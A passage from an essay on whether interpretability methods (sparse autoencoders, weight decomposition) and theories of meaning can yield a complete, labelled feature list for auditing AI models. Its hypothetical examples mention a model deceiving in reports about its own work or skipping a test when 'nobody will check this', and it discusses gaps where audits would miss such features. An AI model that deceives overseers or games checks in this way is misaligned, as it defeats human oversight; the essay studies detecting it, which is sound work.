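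Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove the strongest result in the auditor's favour in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K atoms from a list, or dictionary, of M atoms, and that the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of K atoms at many different strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that only one dictionary of M atoms can describe all the activations exactly, K atoms at a time. No dictionary of any size can describe them all with fewer than K atoms at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K for some activations.

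Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own and has to call it a "sidewalktree without a sidewalk". When scenes vary enough, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is so strong that one could take it as evidence against their starting assumption, a precise version of the claim that all of a model's features are directions.

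The proof also assumes endlessly varied data, but real training data are finite. Suppose an autoencoder has as many atoms as there are records, and each atom points at one record. If the encoder distinguishes the records, the autoencoder can reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active atom. This dictionary is just a copy of the data, yet no other perfect reconstruction has a lower penalty, because vectors that add up to a record can't have a smaller total length than the record itself.

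Real dictionaries are far smaller than that. The largest that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 atoms for 8 billion records. The loss can keep falling after a dictionary has reached the right number of atoms, so an auditor cannot take a low loss as a sign that the list is complete. Longer lists also do not simply add entries to shorter ones. Hänni and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, an older technique, does work this way, since adding an eleventh direction leaves the first ten unchanged. However, it cannot return more directions than there are neurons, which rules it out for features in superposition.

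### What changes as a dictionary grows

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower atoms often replace one broad atom, which they call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an atom for base64, a way of writing any data as text, which a larger dictionary replaced with separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. An auditor might not mind this as long as all the dictionaries cover the same content and differ only in how finely they divide it.

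In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, and two for Gemma 2 2B. For each comparison, they moved atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the atom carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the atom duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

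In the dictionary with 1,536 atoms, 657 had no close match in the dictionary with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, but it could still be the beginning of a single long list. The shrinking gains from larger dictionaries are more discouraging. Going from 768 to 98,304 atoms cut the average error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling cut it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

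To test whether the atoms could be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 atoms. It represented each one as a sum of about four "meta-atoms" from a set of 2,304. An atom for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into meta-atoms for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time.

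This looks mainly like a fault in the method. The loss favours compounds, for the same reason that it favours nine atoms for coloured shapes over six. But the meta-atoms explained only 55% of the variation in the atoms' directions. The model may have a separate feature for Einstein, since knowing who he was takes more than knowing that he was a famous German scientist. In that case both "scientist" and "Einstein" belong on the list, and dividing atoms as finely as possible would also be a mistake. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. They advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task, but an auditor who wants to cover everything has no specific task to guide that choice.

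### Atoms with holes in them

A more troublesome fault is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One dictionary had an atom that seemed to mean "starts with S". It responded to most such words but not to "short", although the model could spell that word. A different atom, specific to "short", also encoded its first letter. Switching that atom off had a large effect on the model's answer, but it had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" direction from the atom.

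This happens because the loss function penalizes total activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles and each contributes 1 to the activations. Using an atom for each gives a total activity of 2. A single atom that points halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well with an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. Since the word "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can merge the two directions for that word and keep the general "starts with S" atom for other words without increasing the loss.

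Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy example with four features and four atoms. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only with another, the more general atom stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. The example had true features to find and the right number of atoms, so the autoencoder's failure to recover them clearly came from the method.

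Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general atom doesn't activate at all and a single other atom activates instead. For example, an atom that appears to mean "deception" might not activate on deception about money if a "fraud" atom had absorbed that part of it. An auditor who found the "deception" atom on the list and relied on it would miss those cases.

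### The same data, a different seed

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If there is one list to find, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and looked for the best one-to-one matching between their atoms. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

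Two dictionaries of 32,768 atoms, trained from different random seeds on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their atoms. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 atoms, the figure was 30%. Adding dictionaries from more seeds reduced the share of unmatched atoms only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in each had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off well above zero.

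Many of the unmatched atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. So a single training run misses features that people would have understood. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not an exhaustive list of the features the model truly uses. They attributed the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves. That would be a failure of training. Longer training increased the overlap, and an older design with the λ penalty was more consistent than TopK. An auditor would hope that larger dictionaries agree more, but they agreed less.

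Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many seeds, models and dictionary sizes, they found that the stable atoms carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable atoms had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare superficial patterns. In an artificial example, training runs with different seeds found the same small region of activation space but divided it up differently. In the same way, someone could describe any position on a field using north and east or using north-east and north-west, and nothing about the field favours either pair.

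If that happens in language models, those regions have no single list of atoms, but an auditor could list the regions instead, as with the circle of weekdays. The rare patterns are harder to dismiss, because a model that behaves dangerously only in unusual circumstances may represent those circumstances with features that rarely occur.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 64% of atoms were stable across seeds when the autoencoder kept 64 atoms active, and 56% when it kept 128. When it kept 256 active, almost none were stable, however long it trained. The same study combined six measurements from a single run to predict which atoms would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable atom, the prediction ranked them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for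 a prediction based only on how often each atom was active. An auditor could use the six-measurement prediction to flag unreliable entries without training many dictionaries, though it would not show what the list is missing.

### Better agreement, on artificial data

Even two runs with identical dictionaries can disagree about which atoms are active. In the pentagon, legal language together with dates gives the same activations as faint French, so we can know all five directions and still not know which description is right. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that some dictionaries always allow this kind of disagreement. They also prove that two autoencoders will nearly agree if their reconstructions are accurate, the atoms that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and the data contain varied enough combinations of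 atoms.

They then redesigned the autoencoder to meet these conditions by allowing atoms to have negative activity, penalising overlap between atoms that tend to occur together, and letting the encoder refine its output over several steps. On artificial data, two runs of the new design shared 99.7% of the atoms that either used for a record, compared with 11% for the standard TopK design. On activations from Pythia 160M, however, the full redesign reached only 37.5%, slightly below the standard design's 39.8%. Allowing negative activity without the other two changes worked best, at 63%.

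Nelson and colleagues suspect a problem with training, because the full redesign had the most accurate reconstructions for Pythia and still produced different features on different runs. Another possible reason is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few directions. Nelson and colleagues had made the artificial data that way, so it had a correct answer to find.

### What even large dictionaries leave unexplained

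Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for evidence about this in the reconstruction errors. They subtracted the reconstruction from the original activations and studied the remainder, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If the remainder consisted of features the dictionary was too small to include, it should shrink steadily as dictionaries grow.

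A linear formula could predict between 15% and 72% of the error from the activations, depending on the dictionary, and this predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues think it contains the features that are still missing. But in the middle layers, at a given level of sparsity, the rest of the error stayed about the same size even when dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. A new autoencoder trained only on this remaining error did worse than one trained on the predictable part, and its atoms were harder to interpret. Leaving the remaining error out damaged the model's predictions in proportion to the error's size, so it is not just harmless noise.

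If the trend continues, larger dictionaries will never account for everything. Some of the error comes from the encoder assigning the wrong activations to its atoms, since a slower, more careful method of assigning them reduced the error very slightly. Using information from autoencoders on earlier layers reduced it more. The rest may be structure that is not a sum of a few directions. This seems the best evidence from sparse autoencoders that the difficulty lies in the model as well as in the method, though it doesn't show what form the missing structure takes.

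The errors were at least predictable. Another linear formula predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in their size, and large dictionaries tended to fail on the same words as small ones. So an auditor could tell where the list is least complete without knowing which features are missing.

### Signs of a stable core

Peng and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They proved that, under their assumptions, larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 90 million texts. About 70% of the atoms in a 4,096-atom dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

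They also found that splitting can reverse. The table gives the share of words in each of four groups that activated, in one of the models, the main atom for "starts with a".

| Number of atoms | Words in "ab" | Words in "ah" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest dictionary could fit only one atom for the whole group. The middle one had compounds such as "starts with a, and specifically with ab", and the general atom failed to activate where these compounds did. The largest could fit both the general atom and the specific ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active atoms per text as the larger ones, which suggests that splitting comes largely from setting that limit too low. On this view, much of what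 Leask and Chanin found resulted from their settings, and large dictionaries with the right settings should not show it.

This is good evidence that dictionaries find something real, but it leaves three gaps for an auditor. First, Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they name the internal activations of language models as the next step. Second, 30% of atoms did not persist, which is too many for a guarantee. Third, the theory implies that dictionaries recover rare features last. It guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the dictionary's size. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles the number. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered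 many more features than the theory guarantees, but recovering rare features last is still a problem for an auditor looking for behaviour that a model shows once in a million conversations.

### Lists that depend on the text

Because common features come first, the list depends on which text the researchers use. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on different collections of text, one of which left out all the datasets built from Wikipedia. Any two of these dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. An older statistical method typically gave an overlap of about 1%, so the dictionaries share a common core, but the rest of each list reflected the choice of text or chance in training.

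This supports a more basic objection. An autoencoder finds patterns in the model's activations, not its weights, and the activations depend on the text as well as on the model. If court reports always cite countries in the same style, the activations will probably contain a pattern for that style, and an autoencoder may assign an atom to that pattern even if the model never uses it. The autoencoder will also miss anything in the model that the text doesn't activate. An auditor wants a list of what is in the model, and only the weights stay the same whatever text the model is given.

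### Taking the weights apart

Several researchers have therefore tried to decompose the weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, so the weights are the natural place to look for them. The first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits that list into components, each as long as the original. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

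For example, in the network with two weights that recalls a number for each animal, we can split the weights, (4, 2), into (3, 3) and (1, −1). For dogs, whose input is (1, 1), the first component contributes 6 and the second contributes nothing. For cats, whose input is (1, −1), the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 2. Each fact has its own component, although both facts use both weights. The components (4, 0) and (0, 2) also add up to (4, 2), but dogs and cats would each need both of them, so the method would reject that split.

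The first method required too much computation for anything but tiny networks, and its results depended heavily on its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation and is more robust. It uses simpler components and trains a separate function to estimate which of them matter for each input. It then checks the estimates by removing random amounts of the components estimated to be unimportant and seeing whether the output changes. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than the first method.

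Random checks can miss a combination of removals that changes the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore adds an adversarial check, which searches for the most damaging combination. This comes closer to supporting the worst-case claim an auditor wants to make. The study decomposed a whole language model, while earlier work had decomposed only parts of one.

A list made by decomposing weights still depends on the data. The components must always add up to the weights, but the rule that only a few should be active applies to particular inputs. Suppose the two-weight network had been trained to recognise only fish, with the input (1, 0), and birds, with the input (0, 1). The best components would then be (4, 0) and (0, 2), which the method rejected for dogs and cats, so the same weights would produce a different list. If the sample contains no input that triggers a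 dangerous mechanism, the rule does not favour giving that mechanism its own component, although its weights must still be included in the total. This is an advantage over decomposing activations, which might contain no trace of the mechanism.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also note that there is more than one way to decompose a model's weights. They narrow the choice by tying each component to the features in the activations that it reads or writes. They demonstrated the method on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model than those in the first experiments. But tying components to features makes the decomposition depend on activations again, and it carries over any flaws in the list of features.

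### Several explanations of one network

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several ways to interpret a single circuit. They also started from possible algorithms and looked for matches in the network's internal states. More than one algorithm matched, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

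Since they checked every candidate, a poor search cannot explain these results. The usual standards for a good explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. The implications for large models are less clear. A network that computes one logical function does so little that many explanations will fit it, while a model that handles all kinds of text puts far more constraints on an explanation. The study also concerned explanations of particular behaviours, and a model could have only one correct set of features even if more than one account of how it uses them fits.

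Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the general problem in causal terms. They distinguish observing that two things occur together, changing one to see whether the other changes, and knowing what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each needs stronger evidence than the one before. A sparse autoencoder supplies only the first kind. It shows that one set of directions reconstructs the activations well, but doesn't rule out that another set would too. Automatic tests of whether an atom has a good label are little help, because they can give high scores even to random structure.

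They argue that evidence narrows the possibilities to a group of explanations that the tests performed so far cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Likewise, if the tone of a text always changes together with its topic, no analysis of the data can show whether the model represents tone and topic separately, but more varied inputs or direct changes to the activations might.

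Having several complete lists of a model's features is a problem for an auditor, because the audit depends on statements of the form "for every feature in this model", and such a statement can be true of one list and false of another. Suppose a model has separate directions for tax advice and for hiding things from the authorities. One dictionary might list those two directions, neither of which would be alarming. Another might list their sum and difference, and the sum would look very much like tax evasion. The auditor would reach different verdicts from the two dictionaries, even though both span the same plane.

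Some newer methods guarantee a unique list, up to the order and scale of its items. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts and recover whichever concepts vary independently across the pairs. The guarantee covers only concepts that change somewhere in the data, so researchers need pairs that differ in the concepts they want to find. They would have such pairs for a danger nobody has thought of only by luck.

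## Whether a feature can be judged on its own

Even if a method found one complete list of a model's features, an auditor would still have to work out what each feature means and decide whether it is dangerous. The independence assumption is that the auditor can do this one feature at a time. If the meaning of each feature depended on all the others, nobody could determine what one feature means without determining what the rest mean, and a little more training might change every meaning at once.

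Holism about meaning is the view that what a representation means depends on its relations to all the others. It differs from holism about storage, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network illustrated. A filing cabinet can hold each sentence of a theory on its own card even if no sentence makes sense without the others. Similarly, an auditor might find a separate part for each piece of information a model stores and still be unable to label any part without considering the others.

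### Why meanings might depend on one another

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued for holism in 1951. When a prediction fails, scientists may give up the hypothesis they were testing, or they may decide that an instrument was faulty or a background theory was wrong. Scientists therefore test statements together, and Quine concluded that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) explains that holism about meaning seems to follow if we also assume that a statement's meaning consists in how we would test it.

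Another route to holism starts from inference. On this view, a word's meaning is its inferential role, the pattern of inferences that people make with it. From "this is a squirrel" we can infer "this is an animal". The word "animal" has similar links to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so chains of inference eventually connect "squirrel" to every other word in the language. The reasoning has three steps:

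1. Some of the inferences people make with a word are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, all of them are.
3. So all of them are.

Atomists reject the first step because they think each word has its meaning independently of the others, usually through a causal link to the things it stands for. Molecularists accept the first step but reject the second because they think only some inferences matter to a word's meaning.

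Full holism has strange consequences. If I learn that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo, my word "elephant" changes its meaning, and so do all my other words. Two people who seem to disagree about whether dogs make good pets don't really disagree, because they mean different things by "dog" and "pet". Similarly, teaching a model one new fact would make every label on an auditor's list out of date.

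The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a version of the view, often associated with language models, in which a word's meaning depends on its pattern of use across a large body of text. Language models learn from such patterns, so their features could plausibly depend on one another to some extent.

### The pet fish

Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore argued that meanings cannot be inferential roles. The meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, but they claimed that inferential roles do not compose in this way. For example, from "it is a pet fish" we can usually infer "it weighs less than three ounces". This doesn't follow from "it is a pet", since many pets are dogs, or from "it is a fish", since many fish are large, or from combining everything that follows from each.

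According to *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, Fodor and Lepore considered this objection more decisive than the one about disagreement, because a determined holist could accept that no two people ever mean the same thing. In *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, they call compositionality "the sovereign test" for theories of word meaning and think practically all current theories fail it.

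The philosopher Ned Block replied that the inference is part of the role of "pet", in the form "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish". If we include that conditional, the roles of "pet" and "fish" together produce the inference. Anyone who refuses to include it has already assumed that some inferences are not part of meaning, and therefore that holism is false.

Block's reply seems to rebut the argument, but it would create a lot of work for an auditor. The entry for "pet" would have to cover what follows if the pet is a fish, a snake, a tortoise and so on. Each entry would then contain the combinations that a list of parts was supposed to spare the auditor from checking.

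Robert Brandom, another holist, accepted that the meaning of a phrase does not follow from the meanings of its parts alone. But he argued that meanings at each level of complexity follow from all the meanings at the level below, and he thought this was enough to explain how people learn a language and understand new sentences. McCullagh uses Brandom's account of inferential roles to argue that theories based on such roles do not have the problem.

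If Fodor and Lepore are right, a model's features are easier to label when they compose, because a part that composes has to contribute the same thing in every context, as "brown" does in "brown dog" and "brown cat". McCoy and colleagues found that moving "clever" from one noun to another had the expected effect on the model, which is evidence that some features behave like this. But Fodor and Lepore's argument gives no reason to expect that each part a model uses in its shortcuts has a single meaning, because the model may never combine those parts systematically.

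### Can only some relations matter?

For molecularists, the meaning of "kill" might depend on "cause" and "die" but not on "Australia". An auditor could then label a feature by examining only a few of its neighbours, but would need to know which ones count. The traditional answer relies on a distinction between statements that are true because of what the words mean, such as "killing causes death", and statements that are true because of how the world is, such as "killing is illegal in Australia". Only the first kind shows which neighbours count. Quine attacked this distinction in the same 1951 paper. Critics of molecularism, including Fodor and Lepore, argue that without the distinction, someone who gives up atomism has no good reason to stop before full holism. Philosophers have become more hopeful about the distinction in recent decades, though it remains controversial.

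In a network, researchers can at least measure how much one feature affects another. They could count only the relations that make a noticeable difference to some behaviour. This would not satisfy Quine, because the result depends on which behaviour they choose and how large a difference they consider noticeable. But an auditor who wants to know whether a feature contributes to deception can ignore relations that have no effect on deception, whether or not they belong to the feature's meaning. However, hundreds of relations that are each too weak to notice might have a large effect together.

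The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami suggested that context decides which relations matter. Two people may have very different beliefs about sugar, but when one offers the other sugar for their coffee, the only relevant beliefs are that it is sweet, has a certain colour and so on. They probably share those beliefs, so the word can have the same meaning for both of them in that conversation. On this view, an auditor would need to give each feature a label for each kind of context.

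### Churchland's state spaces

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who defended connectionism, thought networks offered a better way to understand meaning. He proposed that a representation's content is its position in a state space, where each point is a possible state of the system. For example, a network that recognises faces might place each face in a space whose dimensions correspond to properties such as nose width. Faces that look alike would be close together. Two people could then have similar concepts without having identical ones, which would avoid the strangest consequences of holism.

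Fodor and Lepore asked how we could match positions in one person's space with positions in another's. Their example in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) is Nebraska. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, so how similar are our concepts of Nebraska? Churchland's proposal measures similarity only within a single space, so it seems to need an independent way of deciding which dimensions two people share, which is the problem of shared meaning again.

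Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we can compare the distances between points, so we don't need to match the dimensions. Suppose network A has two hidden units, which take the values (0, 0) for red, (0.3, 0) for purple and (0, 0.4) for yellow. Network B has three hidden units, which take the values (1, 1, 1), (1, 0.4, 1) and (0.2, 1, 1) for the same colours.

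| Colours | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red and purple | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Red and yellow | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Purple and yellow | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Every distance in network B is twice the corresponding distance in network A, even though the activations look unrelated. The correlation between the two sets of distances is therefore 1, the highest possible. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in either network together would not change it.

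Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples came from measurements of light at different wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell encoded them in four ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units. Networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87, although each had started from different random weights. Networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 for three of the encodings and somewhat lower for the fourth.

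The agreement between "species" is less impressive than it looks, because three of the four encodings were already correlated before any training. Two had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The fourth, which numbered the samples in order, was almost unrelated to the others.

In their second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and used two encodings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, networks that used the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another. Their correlation with their own inputs was only 0.23 for one encoding and 0.33 for the other, so they had not just copied the arrangement of the inputs. But the correlation between networks with different encodings fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most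 likely reason was that they had trained these networks for less time.

They published a fuller study in 2000. Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) describes how they ranked the pairs of samples from closest to most distant in each network and compared the rankings. All the networks with at least three hidden units had similar rankings.

Colours may be an unusually easy case. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of networks. The networks trained on colours consistently arranged them in ways that matched human judgments. However, different networks trained to recognise faces sometimes arranged the faces differently, and their arrangements did not always match people's sense of which faces look alike.

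### Does the same arrangement mean the same thing?

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. Even if we can match two neural spaces, we need a further argument that matching points have the same meaning. They also imagined a group of neurons whose activity causes an animal to flee. If we put the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, into a larger brain, their activity might no longer cause flight, or do anything in particular, because their effect depends on what else they connect to.

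Distances alone cannot fix meaning. A network for tastes might separate sweet, sour and salty by exactly the distances in the table, but its point for "sweet" would not mean "red". Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same samples, which keeps the link to the world fixed. By 1998 Churchland also held that a point's content depends on both its position relative to other points and its causal relations to the outside world.

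Fodor and Lepore thought this conceded their point. If causal links to red things give one representation its content, they saw no reason why causal links to dogs shouldn't give another its content, regardless of its position. An auditor could happily accept this conclusion, since we could then label each feature by finding out what it responds to.

Shea offers a compromise. In many trained networks, the points for similar samples form clusters. He uses the distances between points to identify the clusters, but not to determine what they mean. A cluster's content depends on the samples that fall into it and how the network is supposed to classify them. Two networks with different numbers of neurons can therefore have clusters with the same content, even if the clusters are arranged differently. An auditor could then label one cluster at a time. However, Shea developed the theory for small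 networks that sort inputs into categories, and he did not think it covered conceptual thought.

Fodor and Lepore also object that similarity of meaning isn't enough. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without, but the difference matters enormously to the person standing there, and much of the purpose of thinking is to detect such differences. An auditor who transferred labels between two models because their arrangements had a correlation of 0.93 would have the same problem, because the models might differ only in how they represent a rare and dangerous situation, which would hardly affect the correlation.

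### Fodor on the fixing of belief

Fodor rejected holism about meaning, but he was a holist about how people decide what to believe. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he distinguished modules, which do specialised jobs such as seeing, from central systems, which form beliefs. Modules use only a limited store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

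Central systems have no such limits. Fodor compared them to science, where evidence for a hypothesis can come from any field and the choice between hypotheses depends on properties of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity. To judge whether some milk is still good, you might consider how it smells, whether you have a cold, and whether there was a power cut last night. "The milk smells fine" means the same whether or not you have a cold, but you should draw a different conclusion from it if you do.

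A fully classical mind could have separate symbols with fixed meanings, and the effect of each symbol could still depend on everything else the mind believes. Suppose an auditor finds the same feature in two models and correctly labels it "nobody will check this". One model might respond to that thought by skipping a tedious test, and the other by checking its own work more carefully, so the auditor could not tell from the label which model was safe.

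### From texts to labels

Researchers usually label an atom by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common. This amounts to an atomist theory of meaning, in which an atom means whatever activates it.

Atomists have long struggled with a problem that also applies to labels. If someone glimpses a small dog at dusk and says "cat", a causal theory needs a reason to count this as a mistake. Otherwise "cat" would mean "cat or small dog at dusk". Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but even atomists don't agree on one. Similarly, if an atom labeled "fraud" also activates on jokes about accountants, either the label is too narrow or the model has made a mistake, and the texts that activate the atom may not be enough to tell which.

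Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a direction inside the model and for the property that the direction represents. Finding a direction does not settle which property it represents. Researchers also need an account of whether the direction's content depends on the inputs that activate it, the outputs it affects, or something else.

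A direction may also carry information that the model does not use, like the variables in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. The ripples might reveal the word the letters spell, even though the pond does not represent it.

Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, as in "the authors that the critic admires are famous", where the verb has to agree with "authors" and not with "critic". Several autoencoder features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Their strongest examples across the whole dataset suggested that many of them had a more specific role, but Smith did not think this gave them a more specific meaning in the circuit he was studying. Adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's, he suggested that a feature's meaning is its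 use in the network, and that this use might not be the same everywhere.

Smith's observation has a less radical explanation. The texts that activate a feature most strongly are a small and unusual sample of all the texts that activate it. A feature might activate on all plural nouns, but most strongly on those in legal documents. The label "plural nouns in legal documents" would then be wrong even though the feature had a single meaning, and examining weaker activations would correct it. To support his interpretation, researchers would have to show that later parts of the network use the same feature differently in different contexts.

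### Testing automatic labels

Researchers can test a label by checking its predictions. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They then had GPT-4 use each label to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of some text, and compared the predictions with the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect score.

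Huang and colleagues tested these labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others. They then changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected how the model used the concept in the label. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the first test, and the second test found that their neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concept.

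Features other than individual neurons also show a gap between what activates them and what they do, although neurons are a hard case because of superposition, and better units might have better labels. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified features and checked whether the model's output changed as their labels suggested. Labels based on activating texts failed to capture these effects. Labels based on the words that a feature makes more likely did better, and combining both kinds of information worked best for describing both what activates a feature and what it does.

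This is roughly what we should expect if Smith is right that a feature's meaning includes its use. It is also encouraging that Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the improvement by looking at two sides of a single feature, without first having to understand every other feature, as full holism would require. An auditor would still want to know how often the combined labels fail.

### How much holism labelling can survive

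The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the facts that determine meanings are interconnected, so changing the facts behind one meaning changes the facts behind all of them. The second is that the meanings themselves are interconnected, so changing one changes all the others. The second follows from the first only if every change in the underlying facts changes the meaning, which need not be true. In an election, for example, every vote helps determine who wins, but changing one vote rarely changes the winner.

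If every difference affected meaning, and those effects mattered for safety, a label would be correct only for one exact state of the entire network, and an auditor could not write it without already understanding all the other features. There is little sign that networks are like this. Laakso and Cottrell's networks arranged colours in nearly the same way despite having different weights, and the antonym vector that Griffiths and colleagues describe has the same effect in unrelated texts. An auditor can ignore differences that never affect behaviour, even though a holist could insist that the meanings still differ slightly in each case.

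The first claim is probably true of trained networks, at least in part. A feature's effect depends on the weights that take it as input, and the model learned those weights along with everything else. A label therefore applies only to a feature in a particular model. The auditor has to test it again after further training because the feature may then do something different, just as neurons for fleeing might in a larger brain.

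If a feature's role also varies with the type of text, its label has to specify the context, for example "marks plural nouns in sentences with relative clauses". Ten contexts for each feature in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would mean about 340 million labels to test. Automatic methods might be able to test that many, but someone has to choose the contexts, and a feature that is harmless in all ten might behave differently in others.

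## What would follow from a complete list

If the other four assumptions hold, an auditor has one complete list of a model's features, with an entry for each piece of the model's knowledge and a correct label on every entry. The sufficiency assumption is that judging the features is then enough to judge the model's behaviour.

### From features to their connections

An auditor has to show that deception features take no part in certain circuits, such as the ones that produce the model's reports about its own work. Looking for a deception feature on the list is not enough, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. The auditor has to check how features act on one another, and the effect of one feature can depend on which others are active.

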